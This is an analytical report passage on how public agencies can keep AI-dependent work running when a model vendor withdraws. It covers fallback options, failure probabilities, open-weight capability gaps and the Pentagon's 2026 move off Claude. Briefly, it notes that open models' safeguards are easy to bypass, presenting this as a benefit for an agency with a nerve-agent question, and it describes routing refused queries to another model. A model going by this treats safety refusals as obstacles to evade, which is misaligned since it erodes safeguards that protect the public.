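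The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. It also has a £500 million fund for British AI companies and plans to spend £750 million on a national supercomputer. These sums are large for public research, but one cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski treat a cluster of that size as the normal unit for frontier work in 2026. It needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5.

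A coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK nevertheless promises Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI. If this is the open-weight model that Woodward and Rogoyski expect from Isambard-AI in late 2026, it is unlikely to match the most capable models. It could still be good enough to summarise reports or sort messages for a public agency.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can buy computers, staff and fallback models but not a continuing right to use American models. They think only the United States and China are on a credible path to independence in frontier AI, and even those two rely on chips from Taiwan or chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

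## How can an agency keep working when a vendor withdraws, and at what cost?

An agency that loses its model during a flood has little time to find another. It needs a fallback, a second system prepared in advance to take over when the first is unavailable. Agencies can arrange a fallback in five main ways, and most will need to use more than one.

| Arrangement | Failures it covers | What it costs | Skills the agency needs | How it goes wrong |
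|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor | An outage, retirement, refusal or withdrawal at the first vendor, or an order against it | A second contract, security approval and repeated testing | Staff who can judge both models' answers | Both vendors depend on the same cloud or come under the same order |
| Common software layer | None by itself, but it speeds up a switch to another model | Building the software and maintaining it | Software engineers | The layer itself fails, or it hides differences between the models |
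| Open-weight model on the agency's machines | Anything that happens at a vendor or on the way to it | Chips, power and staff, in quiet years too | Engineers who can run and secure a model | The model is too weak or out of date, or the machines are too few |
| Weights held in escrow | Mainly the vendor's insolvency or its abandonment of the product | The escrow agent's fee, secure storage and machines to run the model | The same engineers, and lawyers to define the conditions for release | The parties dispute the release, or the deposit is old or incomplete |
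| Manual procedure | Any failure of the AI system | Staff time and regular training | Knowledge of the work itself | There is too much work, or staff have forgotten how to do it |

### Second vendors and exchangeable models

The simplest way to use a second vendor is to leave its account idle until the first one fails. This is cheap but risky, because vendors often limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and a new or little-used account may have a low limit. An agency could switch and then find that the second vendor accepts only a tenth of its requests. If it instead sends the second vendor a small share of its ordinary work all year, staff get to know the model and notice when something breaks. This requires some duplicated testing and may reduce the agency's volume discount.

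A common software layer sits between the agency's programs and the models. The programs send every request in one format, and the layer translates it for whichever model is in use. Newer Claude models reject the temperature setting, for example, and engineers could remove it once in the layer instead of in forty programs.

Wei and Shu, in the most detailed published proposal of this kind for military systems, want the state to own everything around the model and treat the model as a replaceable part. The same design would suit an emergency office. Suppose the office receives the message "water on the stairs, two children here". The first layer records where the message came from. The office's routing software sends it to model A and, if A doesn't answer within ten seconds, to model B. Both models have to reply in the same form, such as an urgency from 1 to 5 and a location, so the dispatcher's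 screen looks the same either way. The office's own rules then decide which answers a person must check, and a dispatcher has to approve sending a boat. A log records the model's version, the prompt and any human correction, so that the office can return to an earlier version if a new one does badly.

Wei and Shu also want each system to have a "degraded mode", a planned way to do less when no approved model is available. They accept that simply stopping may be safer than carrying on unchecked, but they call a system brittle if it stops and the agency has no replacement. For allied armies, they suggest agreeing on common formats for logs and approvals instead of buying the same model.

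The proposal is sensible, but Wei and Shu haven't tested it or estimated its cost. They also want the state to control what a system refuses, which software around the model can only partly achieve. The software can send a refused question to another model, but that model may refuse too. The design also assumes that models give advice and people act on it, so an agency that uses agents to send requests or change records would have to slow them down. The software layer also adds another point of failure, and if a contractor owns it, the agency will depend on the contractor instead of a model developer.

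### Local models, escrow and paper

An open-weight model on the agency's own machines keeps running when a vendor closes the account or the internet connection fails. Its cost depends mainly on its size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. The agency would need eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to load the model, and perhaps 16 to serve many people. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes. Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the equipment would cost $640,000 for Kimi K3 on 16 chips and $40,000 for gpt-oss-120b.

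Staff may cost more than the small machine that runs the model. Engineers have to install security updates, protect the weights from tampering and be available to start the model at any hour. An agency with only two such engineers may be unable to run the model if both live in a district that floods.

With escrow, the vendor deposits a copy of its model's weights with a neutral third party, which releases them to the agency if certain events occur. Companies have long done this with the source code of ordinary software, often for a few thousand dollars a year. A frontier model would cost far more to store because the escrow agent would become a target for spies. Many developers would also refuse to deposit their weights.

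Escrow works best when the vendor becomes insolvent. US bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using licensed intellectual property, including trade secrets, after a bankrupt licensor abandons the contract, and the escrow deposit gives the customer a copy to use. Escrow works poorly in a dispute over permitted uses, because the vendor will argue that the conditions for release have not been met. It is also slow, because the agency receives a model file, perhaps without the software that served it efficiently, and may have no machines that can run it. An escrow agreement should therefore cover the serving software and instructions, require a new deposit with each version, and let the agency watch the escrow agent start the model once a year.

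Only a manual procedure works no matter what has happened to the AI. Ireland's health service went back to pen and paper in May 2021, when a ransomware attack made it shut down its computers. Care continued, but hospitals cancelled many appointments. An agency that plans to work by hand has to decide which work to drop. If 600 messages arrive each hour and staff can read only 200, they need a quick rule for choosing which to read, such as taking phone calls first and ignoring reposts. They also need practice, which they lose if the model does all the sorting for two years.

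### How much protection does each backup add?

Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a crisis. If two vendors fail independently, the chance that both are unavailable is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%.

Vendors seldom fail fully independently. If 30% of each vendor's failures come from a cause that disables both, its 10% chance of failure splits into 3% from the shared cause and 7% from causes that affect it alone. The agency then loses both vendors if the shared cause occurs (3%) or if each has its own failure at the same time (0.07 × 0.07, or 0.49%). The total is about 3.5%, three and a half times the 1% for independent vendors.

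| The agency has | Calculation | Chance that no model works |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.10 | 10% |
| Two independent vendors | 0.10² | 1% |
| Two vendors with a shared cause | 0.03 + 0.07² | About 3.5% |
| Three vendors with the same shared cause | 0.03 + 0.07³ | About 3.0% |
| Two vendors with a shared cause, plus a local model that fails 5% of the time | (0.03 + 0.07²) × 0.05 | About 0.17% |

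Adding a third vendor hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Even a modest local model helps a great deal if it fails independently of the vendors. But the 5% failure rate applies only if somebody maintains the local model. If the model is untested and fails 40% of the time, the chance of having no model rises to 1.4%.

Two vendors can fail at the same time if they depend on the same cloud or network company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A government order could also stop both vendors. The US order of June 2026 named only one company's models, but a similar order could cover several, so a Portuguese fire agency may gain little by using two American vendors instead of one. A security flaw in software that both vendors use might force both to shut down for repairs. One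 vendor's failure can also cause the other to fail, if the first vendor's customers all switch at once.

The local model and the agency's network connection can also fail from the same cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the flood reaches the agency's server room and cuts its network connection. That alone would leave the agency without a model nearly six times as often as all the failures in the last row of the table. The agency could avoid this by putting the machines in another town, provided the connection between the towns doesn't run along the same river.

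### What does an open-weight fallback give up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. This does not fit Grogan's claim that open models had reached the frontier by March. Epoch published the finding on 29 May, before Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so the gap may have changed.

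How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models judge photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. On cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

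These figures may understate how far open models lag, since developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Its data are imperfect, and some outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

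An open model that is only a few months behind can still be much worse at the hardest work. The British and American government institutes that test AI examined Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. It scored 32% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, the best result for an open-weight model at that point, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running any code the attacker likes, on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. Still, an agency that uses a frontier model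 to find flaws in a power grid would lose a lot by falling back on an open one.

An agency that uses AI only to sort messages might lose very little by switching to an open model. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025. If GPT-5 could do the job, a good open model probably can too.

Agencies that can't use Chinese models have fewer options. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model from August 2025, scored 140.8, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6 and more than 18 below GPT-5.5 Pro. Newer American open models may have narrowed the gap, but an agency should check the score of the model it is allowed to run rather than rely on the average for the best open models.

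Open models have some advantages. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found them much cheaper to run for cyber work, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. The weak safeguards worry AISI because criminals benefit too. But if an agency has a legitimate question about a nerve agent, they make a refusal less likely to stop its work.

Moving prompts from one model to another can also reduce quality, even between equally capable models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that one small model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A layout that worked well on one model was not much more likely than other layouts to work well on another. Current models are probably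 far less sensitive to layout, so an agency can't use the 76 points as a forecast, but it still has to test its prompts on the fallback model.

Missing connections to other software may matter more than the model or the prompt. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or use a model inside an inbox. This is one person's impression, but a fallback that can't reach the agency's maps and mail would have the same problem.

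### What did it take to replace Claude?

The Pentagon had no tested fallback on its classified networks when it decided to drop Claude in February 2026. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month just to begin moving military operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

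Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who had already lost Claude and were searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others were slow to comply because they expected the two sides to settle. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, posed a particular difficulty because it used many prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code. Joe Saunders, the head of a security contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

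According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, an office could apply for an exception to the removal order only if its work was critical, it had no viable alternative and it submitted a plan to reduce the risk. An office with a fallback ready would therefore have had to switch at once, while an unprepared one could ask for more time. The rule is reasonable for a single removal, but it weakens offices' incentive to prepare for the next one.

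The Pentagon also found new suppliers. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that new entrants said in May that the Pentagon had cut the time for bringing a vendor onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or more to under three months. Saunders's estimate could still be right, because he meant a working system built on a model, and approving the vendor is only one step towards that. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced the eight agreements, does not describe the architecture that is supposed to prevent lock-in.

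Two of the eight companies, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, make open models. Emil Michael wants these as an "American alternative" to Chinese ones, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). If the agreements let the Department keep the weights, the models could also serve as a fallback that no vendor can withdraw. The announcement does not mention this.

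By 10 September, Michael was telling reporters that the move was about 90% complete and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth set his six-month deadline, an official told the BBC that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had good reason to present the move as quick and popular, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Perhaps the main Maven workflows had moved and some users had kept Claude, but the two accounts are hard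 to reconcile fully.

It is also unclear how well the replacements work. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that outsiders could not tell whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. When Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for some other use, such as finding software flaws with Mythos.

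Contractors have had to do similar work. National Law Review reports that companies across the defence industry have received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. A company that doesn't know which models its software vendors use can't answer such a request safely.

### A six-month replacement or a two-day switch

The Pentagon was fortunate that Claude kept running on its networks during the phase-out, which gave it months to look for a replacement while many offices still used the old model. A civilian office whose account closes on the first day has to do without the old model while it looks for a replacement.

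Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office receives 1,000 damage reports a day, and staff can process all of them with a model but only 400 by hand. If the office needs 180 days to replace the model, its backlog grows by 600 reports a day and reaches 108,000. If it has already tested a second model and needs two days to change the settings, rerun its tests and brief the staff, the backlog reaches 1,200.

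A weaker local model is an option between the two. If staff switch to it on the third day and process 800 reports a day until the full replacement is ready, the office falls behind by 1,200 reports in the first two days and 35,600 in the other 178. The total backlog of 36,800 is about a third of what it would be without any fallback.

Whether the tested switch is worth its price depends on how likely the office is to lose its vendor. Suppose the switch costs $600,000 a year to maintain, and each late report costs $50 in overtime. An unprepared office would spend $5.4 million to catch up and a prepared one $60,000, a saving of $5.34 million. The switch then breaks even if the chance of losing the vendor in a given year is about 11%. Many offices would put the chance lower than that, and for them a cheaper fallback makes more sense. An office that reads calls for rescue can't use this calculation,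 because catching up later doesn't help someone who needed rescue immediately.

### How should an agency prepare?

An agency can begin by ranking the functions that use a model by how much harm an hour without it would cause. This also shows where models are in use, including inside products from other companies. The next step is to set a tolerable downtime for each function, meaning how long the agency can do without the model before the harm becomes serious. An emergency office might arrive at something like this:

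| Function | Tolerable downtime | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting calls for rescue | 10 minutes | Staff work by hand until the local model takes over |
| Translating public warnings | 1 hour | The local model, with a fluent speaker checking the text |
| Updating the map of blocked roads | 4 hours | The second vendor |
| Writing the weekly report to the governor | 5 days | Staff write it themselves |

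The downtimes limit the cost. If only the first two functions need a local model, the agency can buy a much smaller machine than it would need to replace everything.

To test the switch, the agency needs a few hundred past cases with answers that experienced staff have agreed on. It should run them on the fallback whenever either model or the prompts change, and check especially for dangerous mistakes. A fallback that gets 94% of messages right but misses messages in Spanish may be worse than one that gets 90% right and misses none of those.

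A rehearsal reveals different problems from a test. The agency could turn off its main model on an ordinary weekday and time how long staff take to resume work. They may discover that the password for the second account has expired, or that the manual forms are on a drive reachable only through the system that is down. A later rehearsal should disable two things at once, such as both cloud vendors, to expose shared causes of failure that nobody had noticed.

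The agency can also use the rehearsals to work out how much notice to ask for. If a full move to another vendor takes 75 days, Anthropic's standard minimum of 60 days' notice before it retires a model is 15 days too short. The agency might ask for 120 days to allow for delays. It should also ask the vendor to keep providing service on the old terms until the move is complete, and to hand over prompts, logs and any fine-tuned weights in a form that another system can use. It needs the second vendor to promise to raise the limit on requests at short notice, and both vendors to list the cloud companies they depend on.

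These terms are easiest to get before signing or at renewal, while the vendor still wants the business. According to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a "smooth transition" only in early March 2026, after the President had ordered the phase-out. The two sides were by then about to face each other in court.
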